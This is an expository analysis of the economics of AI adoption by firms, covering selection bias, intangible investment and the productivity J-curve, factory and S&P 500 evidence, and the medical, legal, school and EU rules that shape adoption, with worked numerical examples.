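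If learning and good organisation help firms profit from AI, firms that have more of both should adopt it sooner. Chatterji and colleagues found some evidence of this among American public companies. They totalled each company's past spending on sales, administration and general management per employee as of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A company with about 2.7 times as much accumulated spending per employee was about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. Outside technology and other research-heavy industries, the estimate fell to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. The measure of organisation is also crude, because it counts advertising and executive salaries along with training.

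These patterns create a selection problem in measuring AI's effect on firms. Firms that learn well adopt early, and they would probably have outperformed others even without AI. Among the public companies, those that already had higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt. A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters would therefore include this earlier advantage in the estimated effect of AI.

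In Damron's data on industries other than textiles, electrified factories produced far more per worker than factories without electricity, but the estimated effect fell by about 60% when Damron followed a smaller set of the same factories over time. One possible explanation is that better-run factories may have been more likely to electrify, which would make the first estimate too high. Damron's explanation is that old factories could not use electricity as fully as new ones designed for it, so following existing factories leaves out part of the true gain. The factory data cannot fully separate the two explanations. This kind of selection seems to have been weaker among the cotton mills, where a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify.

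To avoid selection bias, a researcher needs firms that changed for reasons unrelated to how well they learn. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used the pressure on employers to offer remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Schubert reasons that firms that learned to manage remote staff also bought software, hired technical people and moved their records online, which would later help them use AI.

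Schubert measured remote work by the share of a firm's American job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and most of 2022, and adoption of generative AI by the share that mentioned it in the year to September 2024. Firms that chose remote work may simply have liked new technology, so Schubert predicted each firm's remote hiring from conditions in 2019. A firm faced more pressure to offer remote work if its own jobs could be done remotely and so could other employers' jobs in the cities where it hired. The estimates control for each condition separately and use only the effect of having both.

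A 10-point increase in remote hiring raised the share of advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points across firms, and by 0.7 points between occupations in the same firm. These effects are very large compared with the average firm's share of about 0.1%, partly because a few firms mentioned generative AI often and most never did. The chance that a firm mentioned it at least once rose by a more plausible 0.9 points, from a base of 3.6%.

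The result held up in several checks. Excluding San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle made little difference. Excluding technology companies halved the effect across firms but barely changed the effect between occupations. In a placebo test, the remote hiring that Schubert predicted for the pandemic did not explain changes in firms' hiring for AI skills, advanced degrees or remote jobs between 2017 and 2019. This makes it less likely that the affected firms were already adopting new technology faster than others.

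The placebo test cannot rule out influences that began only with ChatGPT. Firms that do office work may have heard about uses of generative AI sooner if they were in cities with many similar firms, whether or not their staff worked from home. Schubert's method would count that as an effect of remote work. Job advertisements are also an indirect measure of adoption, since a firm can give every employee a chatbot without mentioning it to applicants.

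Even if remote work did speed up AI adoption, better learning may be only part of the reason. Schubert found that remote hiring led firms to look for more technical and managerial skills, which supports the learning explanation. But the effect on AI adoption was considerably larger among firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert interprets these orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that the firms used AI to automate work they found hard to coordinate remotely.

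## Complementary investment and its delayed payoff

Firms may have to buy software, hire technical staff and move their records online when they adopt AI, if they did not do so during the pandemic. An insurer that buys an AI tool for claims needs its old claims in a consistent digital form and needs software that connects the tool to its payment system. It also has to pay for training and new procedures.

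Intangible capital is economists' term for lasting assets without physical form, such as skills, software and procedures. Official statistics count the insurer's software as investment, but not its training or procedures.

Firms that already have some of these assets use more AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that American factories used more AI in 2021 than similar factories if they spent more on cloud computing, already used statistical forecasting software or tracked their production closely. Owning more computers on site made no clear difference.

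### Why firms spread the spending out

Rebuilding a whole firm at once costs more than rebuilding it in stages. The few people who understand the new system can't help every department at the same time, and customers wait longer while everyone is learning. Economists call these extra expenses adjustment costs and usually assume doubling the amount of change more than doubles them.

Suppose a firm has 12 departments to rebuild around AI. Rebuilding n of them in one year costs $10,000 × n² in overtime, mistakes and lost sales. Each department gains $40,000 a year, starting in the year the firm rebuilds it.

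| Years taken | Departments per year | Adjustment costs | Gains missed by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $1.44 million | $0 | $1.44 million |
| 2 | 6 | $0.72 million | $0.24 million | $0.96 million |
| 3 | 4 | $0.48 million | $0.48 million | $0.96 million |
| 4 | 3 | $0.36 million | $0.72 million | $1.08 million |
| 6 | 2 | $0.24 million | $1.20 million | $1.44 million |

The firm does best to spread the rebuilding over two or three years. If better AI raised the annual gain to $100,000 per department, two years would still be the cheapest schedule, and the firm would rebuild all 12 departments at once only if the gain exceeded $120,000. A large improvement in AI may therefore speed up adoption only slightly.

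Accounting rules give managers with a fixed annual budget, or a bonus that depends on this year's profit, another reason to delay spending on AI. Most companies rent AI instead of building it (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*), so they record cloud fees and engineers' salaries as running costs. These costs reduce the current year's profit in full, whereas accountants spread the cost of a new building over decades.

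In the 2021 factory survey, 43% of plant managers named cost as a barrier to using AI, 28% named difficulty finding uses for it, and only 12% named a lack of expertise. AI has since become much cheaper to try, but the cost of reorganising a factory has probably fallen less.

Uncertain returns can also make it sensible to delay an investment that looks profitable. Suppose a project costs $1 million and is equally likely to be worth $1.8 million or $0.4 million. Investing now gives an expected profit of $100,000. If a small pilot could reveal the outcome within a year, the firm would invest only in the good case, for an expected profit of $400,000 minus the cost of the pilot and the delay. Waiting is valuable because the firm can't resell training or abandoned procedures if the project fails.

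A firm that is waiting because it doesn't yet know whether a project will work looks, from outside, much like one that lacks skilled staff or has timid managers. Choo notes that these causes call for different remedies. A training subsidy, for example, would do little for a firm that has the staff but is still unsure about the project.

### The computer productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Businesses had been investing in information technology for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. It picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again after 2004.

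In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded from data on individual firms that computers were raising productivity well before the national figures improved. They also found that the value of a firm's computers depended heavily on how much the firm had invested in reorganising its work.

Brynjolfsson and Yang used stock market values to estimate the size of that investment. Their paper, *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, studied more than 1,000 American firms over eight years and found that each additional dollar of computers was associated with up to $10 of additional market value. Other kinds of capital had no such premium. A $1 computer can't be worth $10 by itself, because a competitor could buy the same one for $1. The paper's model suggests that investors were also valuing intangible assets, such as the procedures and skills that firms had built around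 their computers.

Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, tested this explanation by adding data on how firms organised their work. Firms that combined many computers with certain organisational practices had disproportionately high market values. The estimate was about $12 of market value per dollar of computers, with a standard error of $4, so the true figure could plausibly lie between $4 and $20.

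Well-run firms might buy more computers and also be worth more for reasons unrelated to computers. The results held when Hitt and colleagues allowed for the possibility that success leads firms to buy computers. But good management is hard to measure, so some of the $12 may reflect it.

### How the productivity J-curve works

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how this unrecorded investment distorts productivity statistics. For example, a firm with an output of 100 might move some staff from production to building new procedures worth 5, which reduces its measured output to 95. The next year those staff return to production, and the procedures raise output to 110. The firm uses the same number of workers and machines throughout.

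| | Before | While building | While using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Procedures built, which statistics miss | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Change in measured productivity | – | −5% | +15.8% |

In the building year, the firm was producing procedures as well as goods, so its productivity did not really fall. In the following year, the whole rise from 95 to 110 appears in the statistics as productivity growth, but 5 of the 15 comes from staff returning to production, and the other 10 is the return on an asset the firm had already paid for.

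A return of 10 a year on an outlay of 5 is unusually high. If the procedures earned 20% a year, they would add only 1 to annual output, and the firm would need five years to recover its spending.

The general formula uses the same accounting. Let y, k and l be the growth rates of measured output, capital and labour, and let α and β be the shares of measured output that pay for capital and labour. Growth in measured total factor productivity is

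a = y − αk − βl.

True output also includes unmeasured intangible investment. Let h be that investment's share of true output and i its growth rate, so true output grows at (1 − h)y + h × i. The firm also has an additional input, its existing intangible capital, which grows at a rate u and earns a share c of true output. Subtracting the contributions of all three inputs gives true productivity growth:

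a* = (1 − h)a + h × i − c × u.

The error in the official figure is therefore

a − a* = c × u − h × (i − a).

The term c × u is the contribution of intangible capital, which makes measured growth too high. The term h × (i − a) is the contribution of intangible investment, which makes measured growth too low.

When a technology is new, firms have little intangible capital but are quickly increasing their investment in it. Suppose measured productivity grows by 1% a year, h is 5%, c is 2%, i is 20% and u is 10%. The error is 0.2 − 0.95 = −0.75 percentage points, so true growth is 1.75%. Later, when c has risen to 6% and i has fallen to 3%, the error is 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 points, so true growth is 0.5%. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, which gives the productivity J-curve its name.

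### How much the official figures may miss

The formula requires a figure for hidden investment, which nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that it accompanies recorded investment in research and development (R&D), computer hardware and software, and estimated the ratio of hidden to recorded investment from market values. Among American public companies between 1962 and 2017, a dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, and a dollar of accumulated R&D with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on what else the estimate controlled for.

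They had no similar data for computers, so they relied on earlier studies and assumed $10 of market value for every dollar of hardware or software, which implies $9 of hidden investment per recorded dollar. On that assumption, US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Software accounted for most of the difference and hardware for about 3 percentage points. R&D had little effect because firms had invested in it at a steady pace for decades, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

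The 15.9% adjustment depends heavily on the assumed ratio of $10. By rough proportion, a ratio of $5 would reduce it to about 7%, and $2 to about 2%. Market values can also exceed recorded assets because a firm faces little competition or investors are too optimistic. If either explains part of the premium on computers, the true adjustment is smaller.

Hidden investment does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official productivity growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Adjusting for hidden investment raises the estimated level of productivity in both periods, but it adds more to growth in the earlier one, so the drop is larger, from 2.20% to 0.71%.

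Official statistics also still understated the gains from software in 2017, more than two decades after firms began investing in it heavily, because that investment kept growing quickly. The upturn in a J-curve therefore has no fixed date. If firms keep increasing their spending on AI, official statistics could understate its effect for decades.

### A productivity loss in American factories

McElheran and colleagues designed questions about AI for a 2021 Census Bureau survey of factories and linked the answers to production records. The survey came before ChatGPT, so it covered tools such as machine vision, speech recognition and AI-guided robots. About 23% of factories used some form of AI. Factories with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than similar factories.

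This comparison would understate the loss if better-run factories were more likely to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding them back. They assumed that this expertise affects productivity only by increasing AI use. This method gives a loss of about 44%, which they apply only to factories whose use of AI depended on the expertise.

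The 44% figure is hard to believe even for those factories. Factories whose managers did not report a lack of expertise used AI only about 0.08 standard deviations more than the others. The estimate therefore multiplies a productivity difference of roughly 5% between the two groups about twelvefold, including any part of that difference unrelated to AI.

The smaller estimate is more credible, and other changes in the factories suggest real disruption. AI use led factories to hold more half-finished goods, invest more in robots and cut staff. The losses were mostly at older factories, and about half of the losses there came from abandoning established management routines.

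McElheran and colleagues conclude that measurement error does not fully explain the loss. In J-curve accounting, a firm's true output stays the same while it builds procedures. But these factories may have lost some output without gaining anything of lasting value. The lost output counts as investment only if the factory got something useful in return, such as staff who understood the new system.

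Early users of AI later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. But these figures cover only businesses that survived. The survey also did not record when each factory adopted AI, so the data cannot show how long a typical factory took to recover.

An earlier 2025 draft of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described its evidence of a J-curve as causal, but the December version says that definitive causal estimates are not the goal.

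### Profits at the largest American companies

In a study published in July 2026 and revised in November, Yu and colleagues looked for a J-curve among 510 companies that have belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 (none) to 5 (AI embedded across the business), based on the discussion of AI in its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (AI used in production).

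The table shows how results at companies outside the technology sector differed from those at a score of 1. The estimates account for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

| AI score | Profit margin | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (exploring) | No clear difference | About 4% lower |
| 3 (pilots) | 2.7 points lower | About 4% lower |
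| 4 (used in production) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 5 (deeply integrated) | 12.6 points higher | No clear difference |

Profit margins dip and then rise well above where they started, but revenue per employee only returns to its starting level. The profit gain comes from few companies, since only 19 outside the technology sector reached a score of 5. When Yu and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip during pilots was no longer statistically significant, but the gain at a score of 5 remained. They do not claim that AI caused either change.

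The scoring method also makes a high score more likely for companies whose AI projects succeed. To score 5, a company must describe AI as central to its strategy and financial performance, which is unlikely if its AI projects have lost money. Scores can also fall, as they did for the restaurant chain Chipotle, which scored 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024. If companies that give up on AI drop to a low score, those that still score high will look more profitable even if AI doesn't raise the average adopter's profits.

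Annual reports can also miss AI use altogether. Apple scored 1 in every year, although its phones have long used machine learning. The study is therefore better evidence that large companies are still at an early stage of adopting AI than that deep adoption will raise their profits.

### Distinguishing a delayed gain from a failed investment

The same early dip would occur if the investment in AI had failed. In the worked example, the firm's measured output is 95 in the building year whether its procedures later raise output to 110 or turn out to be useless. Choo warns against taking weak early performance as a sign that gains will follow.

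Studying only the businesses that survive can make a failure look like a delayed success. Suppose 100 factories, each with an output of 100, adopt AI. Twenty close, and the other 80 each reach an output of 106. The survivors' output has grown by 6%, but the total output of the original group has fallen by about 15%.

To distinguish a delayed gain from a failure, researchers would need to know when each firm adopted AI and follow every firm for several years, including those that closed or gave up. They would also need records of what each firm built, such as the hours it spent on training and the procedures it wrote. If staff still use those procedures two years later, the firm probably has an asset, but if they have gone back to the old ones, the early loss was probably a waste. An experiment would be more convincing, and a large firm could run one by choosing at random which offices get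 money for training and redesign first, then comparing them with those that have to wait.

People who expect a J-curve should also say in advance how large the gain will be and when it should arrive, because if they keep postponing the expected date, they can never be proved wrong. A firm that spends 5 on procedures and expects a 20% return should see its annual output rise by about 1 once they are in use. If it sees no gain after several years, the investment has failed.

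Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden assets from companies' market values, so these values offer an earlier test. Yu and colleagues found that, outside the technology sector, companies running AI pilots had no higher market value relative to their recorded assets than companies without AI. This counts slightly against the idea that their profits were lower because they were investing in something valuable. But even if the whole 2.7-point fall in margins were investment, it would add only about 1% to the value of a company worth two and a half times its annual revenue. The study could not reliably detect a difference that small.

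### What national productivity figures show

American output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (December 2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has only returned to its long-run rate. The recent period also begins three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic.

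Quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend. Annualized growth was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in March, and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). It was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, though the bureau first estimated it at 3.6%. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year.

Output per hour, unlike total factor productivity, rises when firms give their workers more equipment. The current boom in AI investment could therefore raise output per hour even if firms became no better at using what they have.

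The bureau's figures could understate productivity growth because they do not separate the hours firms invest in building procedures for AI from other work. If firms moved an additional 0.5% of all working hours into building these procedures, measured growth that year would be about half a percentage point lower, even though nobody worked less efficiently. National productivity growth of 2.4% is therefore compatible with either almost no gain from AI so far or a moderate gain that the statistics partly miss.

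## Regulation, liability and professional rules

A firm that is ready to pay for AI and reorganise its work may still need permission to use it. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator to approve a diagnostic tool. A company that sells legal advice from a chatbot may break a state law that reserves that work for lawyers. Rules can also speed up adoption, as when insurers agree to pay for a new test.

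The table separates seven kinds of rule. The times are typical or drawn from the American cases below, and individual cases vary widely.

| Rule | Who must act | Evidence required | Time | Uses that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Maker, then regulator | Tests of safety and performance | Months for a familiar product, years for a new kind | Office software, advice a professional can check |
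| Licensing | Legislature, court or professional body | A person's training and exams | Years, since the law must change | Help for licence holders, self-help |
| Liability | Courts and insurers | Proof of harm and who caused it | Years per lawsuit | Uses where errors cost little |
| Data protection | Firm that holds the data | A lawful reason to use it, safeguards | Weeks to months | Data that identify nobody |
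| Payment | Insurers, public or private | Proof that the service is established and useful | Often years | Uses that pay for themselves |
| Public procurement | Government buyer | Bids that meet a specification | Months to over a year | Free tools, small purchases |
| Ban | Governing body | Often none | Immediate | Use elsewhere, on personal devices |

Most of these rules apply to particular uses, so a hospital can use AI to plan its staff rota now but might wait years to use it for diagnosis. Delays also add up when steps must happen in order. A public hospital might wait for a device to be approved, then for insurers to cover it, and then for its purchasing department to compare bids. If the last step takes a year, the maker may have replaced the product before the hospital receives it.

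Rules can also conflict. A developer needs data on patients' ethnicity to test whether a diagnostic tool works equally well for every ethnic group, but European privacy law restricts that data. The EU widened the legal basis for this kind of testing in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Medical approval and payment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded administrative software, patient records and wellness apps from this category. Congress also excluded some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to professionals, provided they can review the basis for the recommendation themselves.

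Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer questions. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices authorised by mid-2025 (96%) were cleared this way. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology (IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026)). This growth of 29% in little more than a year does not suggest that approval is a serious obstacle for familiar kinds of product.

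Clearance can be quick partly because the evidence behind it is limited, so hospitals have to do more of the testing. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that among models from 2024 whose makers gave the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. A tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. A careful buyer therefore has to repeat the testing, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis predictor.

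The FDA designed its review system for devices that stay the same, so a maker that retrains a model may need a new clearance. In 2019 the agency proposed letting makers describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new submission. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on using them for AI devices in August 2025, six years after its proposal.

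Generative AI is further behind in gaining authorisation. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device by June 2026. In August the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The agency still has to turn the paper into rules. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a secondary account, describes a pilot that lets manufacturers supply some products to patients before proving they are safe. If that account is accurate, the pilot shortens the wait but leaves patients bearing more of the risk.

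A hospital may leave an approved tool unused if nobody pays for it. For example, insurers rarely paid for software that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries until October 2025, when private coverage widened. In January 2026, a permanent billing code replaced the software's temporary one. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that the software's share of claims for the relevant heart scans rose from 1.90% in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026. That rise corresponds to a slope of about 2.7 a year in the contagion equation, compared with 1.0 for hybrid corn in Iowa.

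Two quarters are too short to establish a trend, and the figures come from a data company whose customers want to know how to get devices paid for. The figures also cover only claims, so they would miss any hospital that used the software without billing for it. But the software was on sale throughout, so payment is the most likely reason for the sudden rise.

Payment can also spread a product that doesn't work well. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001. Radiologists received $7 more per screening if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that the seven that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without detecting more cancer, and other large studies had similar results. Medicare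 ended the extra payment in 2018.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". In 2025, according to Mousa, American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

Regulation and malpractice insurance both limit the use of AI that makes diagnoses without a doctor. The FDA treats software that assists a doctor differently from software that works alone, and the maker of an autonomous tool has to show that it will reject any scan it cannot read. IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools on the market. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, needs two photographs of a set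 resolution, and refers the patient to a specialist if the pictures are poor. Some malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that a doctor has not reviewed, and few hospitals can risk operating without that cover.

Some hospital leaders think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* argues that AI is not ready to replace them at any meaningful scale.

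Something besides the ban on unsupervised diagnosis is limiting adoption, because many radiologists don't use even the hundreds of assistive tools that are already approved. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which 19% of those who had begun piloting or using it reported a high degree of success. Most of these tools look for a single condition in one type of scan. They can also add work because somebody has to decide which of their detections are false, as the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

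Demand also grew when earlier technology made radiologists faster. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Reading scans also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals, though the share is probably higher for the many who now work remotely. Rules therefore explain why a radiologist still signs every report, but they explain much less of why radiologists make so little use of the tools they are allowed, or why hospitals want more radiologists.

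### Who pays for mistakes

Liability can discourage buyers even after a regulator has approved a product. The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this by promising to compensate clinics for damages caused by the software's errors, provided they follow the FDA label when using it.

A maker's promise to pay for errors can make a sale possible when the maker knows more about its product than the buyer does. Suppose a tool saves a hospital $200 per scan, and a harmful error costs $50,000. The maker knows from its tests that such errors occur in 0.1% of scans, an expected loss of $50 per scan. The hospital cannot check this and fears a rate of 1%, or $500 per scan, so it refuses to buy. If the maker agrees to pay for errors, it can charge anything between $50 and $200 per scan and both sides gain. A maker whose true error rate was 1% would lose money on that offer, so the promise is evidence that the tool's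 error rate is low.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' organisations are asking the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The objection is that a fault in one model can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. A large company might survive the resulting claims, but a start-up probably would not. Strict liability for developers could therefore make hospitals more willing to buy these tools but leave them with fewer suppliers.

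Developers also want to know the rules before they invest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework, "in either direction", could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses that would benefit from lighter rules, so its admission that rules can be too weak is notable.

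### Legal services

American states make it illegal for anyone without a law licence to apply legal knowledge to another person's circumstances. A developer can't get a licence for its software by showing that it performs well, because licences are for people who have trained and passed an exam.

The restriction covers some very simple help. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that more than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond. New York offers a form with boxes to tick, but one box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision. A chatbot that gave the same explanation could face the same restriction.

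LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced claims of unlicensed legal practice in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey since 2011. In Missouri it compensated customers and changed how it did business. The threat of lawsuits made automation more expensive to offer but did not keep it out of the market, as LegalZoom is still operating.

People who represent themselves are exempt, and many of them already use AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of such litigants' filings, though this figure is approximate because detection software makes mistakes. In the case Kalish discusses, a woman who had settled a disability claim dismissed her lawyer after consulting ChatGPT, then allegedly used it to write more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist.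 The insurer is suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence, among other things. A ruling for the insurer could lead AI companies to restrict legal answers for everyone.

Lawyers may use AI, but professional bodies are setting conditions. In Florida, a lawyer who signs a court document now confirms that they have verified the authorities it cites, including any that AI produced (State Bar of Wisconsin, *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*). A proposed Florida Bar opinion would also keep AI agents from questioning witnesses under oath or negotiating claims (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*).

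Members of the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in October. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that lawyers should not charge for the time AI saves them or for the time they spend learning to use it. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour for a contract that takes ten hours without AI and six with it, the fee falls from $3,000 to $1,800. The client receives the whole saving, and the lawyer has to find four hours of other work to make up the lost income. This is fair to the client, but it gives lawyers who bill by the hour little reason to learn to use AI.

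Utah and Arizona both relaxed the rule that only lawyers may own law firms, and Utah also let approved organisations apply for exemptions from the licensing rules. Utah later raised its entry requirements, even though its regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised organisations fell from 39 to 11 in Utah and rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona. Rules clearly affect how many new kinds of legal business open, but these counts do not show how many of the businesses use AI or charge less. Curl and colleagues also mention concerns about private equity owners and investors who finance mass lawsuits.

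### Why cheaper drafting may not mean cheaper law

Curl and colleagues argue that legal services could remain expensive even without licensing rules. Clients want outcomes, such as winning a case, and the outcome of a dispute depends on how good each side's work is relative to the other's. If drafting becomes cheaper for both sides, both may draft more.

A standard economic model of contests shows how this works. Suppose two parties are fighting over $1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. If a page costs c dollars, a party that files x pages against an opponent's y gains on average

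1,000,000 × x/(x + y) − cx.

When both sides choose their best response to each other, each files 250,000/c pages. Its spending is therefore $250,000, whatever a page costs.

| | Cost per page | Pages per side | Spending per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | $250 | 1,000 | $250,000 |
| Both use AI | $25 | 10,000 | $250,000 |
| Both use AI, and the court allows 1,000 pages each | $25 | 1,000 | $25,000 |

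In this model, AI makes each page 90% cheaper but saves the clients nothing unless the court limits the number of pages. Each side still has a strong reason to adopt AI, because a party that used it while its opponent did not would win 91% of the time. Law firms could therefore adopt AI quickly while their clients' bills stayed the same, so the argument supports a prediction about prices better than one about the speed of adoption.

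Curl and colleagues' main evidence is the digitisation of documents, which made documents easier to search but also gave lawyers far more material to demand from each other. Large American companies reported that their major litigation costs rose from an average of $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. Neither figure shows that digitisation was the cause, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Companies may have faced more lawsuits, and longer contracts may protect clients better.

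The argument does not apply to work without an opponent, such as drafting a will. AI could also save small law firms time on work that needs no licence. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could charge for. AI that found clients and sent invoices would leave them more time for legal work without any change in the law.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

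The two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI on the same day in September 2026. New York City banned it in classes up to eighth grade (about age 14) for the school year and allowed a limited set of approved tools in high schools. Los Angeles barred its estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for one year (Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). New York's ban covers nearly 600,000 students, or two thirds of its enrolment, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

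In March, New York's school district proposed leaving most decisions about student use of AI to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and in June the district put the policy on hold. It also paused software purchases over the summer, which can keep new products out of schools even without a rule about AI.

Neither district has set a test that an AI company could pass to end these bans. New York campaigners who support the restrictions also complain that the city has no measures for evaluating AI tools. The districts have a year to write longer-term policies. Their earlier bans on ChatGPT, imposed in the winter of 2022–23, did not last. New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it by May, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts try to reverse course again.

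New York's ban still allows pilots in some schools and places few limits on staff, and neither district controls what students do on their own phones at home. Most other American districts have not banned AI. The restrictions will slow the sale of classroom products in two very large markets, but they will probably have less effect on how many students use a chatbot for homework.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

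The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. The high-risk category also includes a bank's use of AI to judge whether a person can repay a loan, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but not its use of AI to draft letters to the same person.

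Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
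| National schemes for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the delay was meant to have technical standards ready before enforcement began. Without them, a firm could not be sure what it had to do to comply. But the delay also prolongs the uncertainty, so a bank that wants to know the cost of compliance before it rebuilds its lending around AI now has a reason to wait until late 2027. The law firm VdA adds that countries have another year to set up their supervised testing schemes, which could have helped the bank learn that cost sooner.

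The high-risk duties have not begun, so they can have discouraged AI use only among European firms that were already preparing for them.

### How much rules slow adoption

In surveys, firms rarely name regulation as their main reason for not using AI. In the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, American non-adopters most often said AI did not apply to their business. In a 2023 ONS survey, 39% of British firms named difficulty finding uses as a barrier, 21% named cost and 16% named a lack of expertise. In the 2021 survey of American factories, respondents also named cost and difficulty finding uses much more often than a lack of expertise. All three surveys are old, and firms that saw no use for AI then may see some now.

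Surveys like these probably understate the effect of rules. A firm that hasn't found a use for AI hasn't yet encountered the rules that might stop it. A clinic is also unlikely to blame the FDA for the lack of a product that no company has tried to sell. And most surveys count a large hospital group and a hairdresser equally, although medical rules affect far more work at the hospital group.

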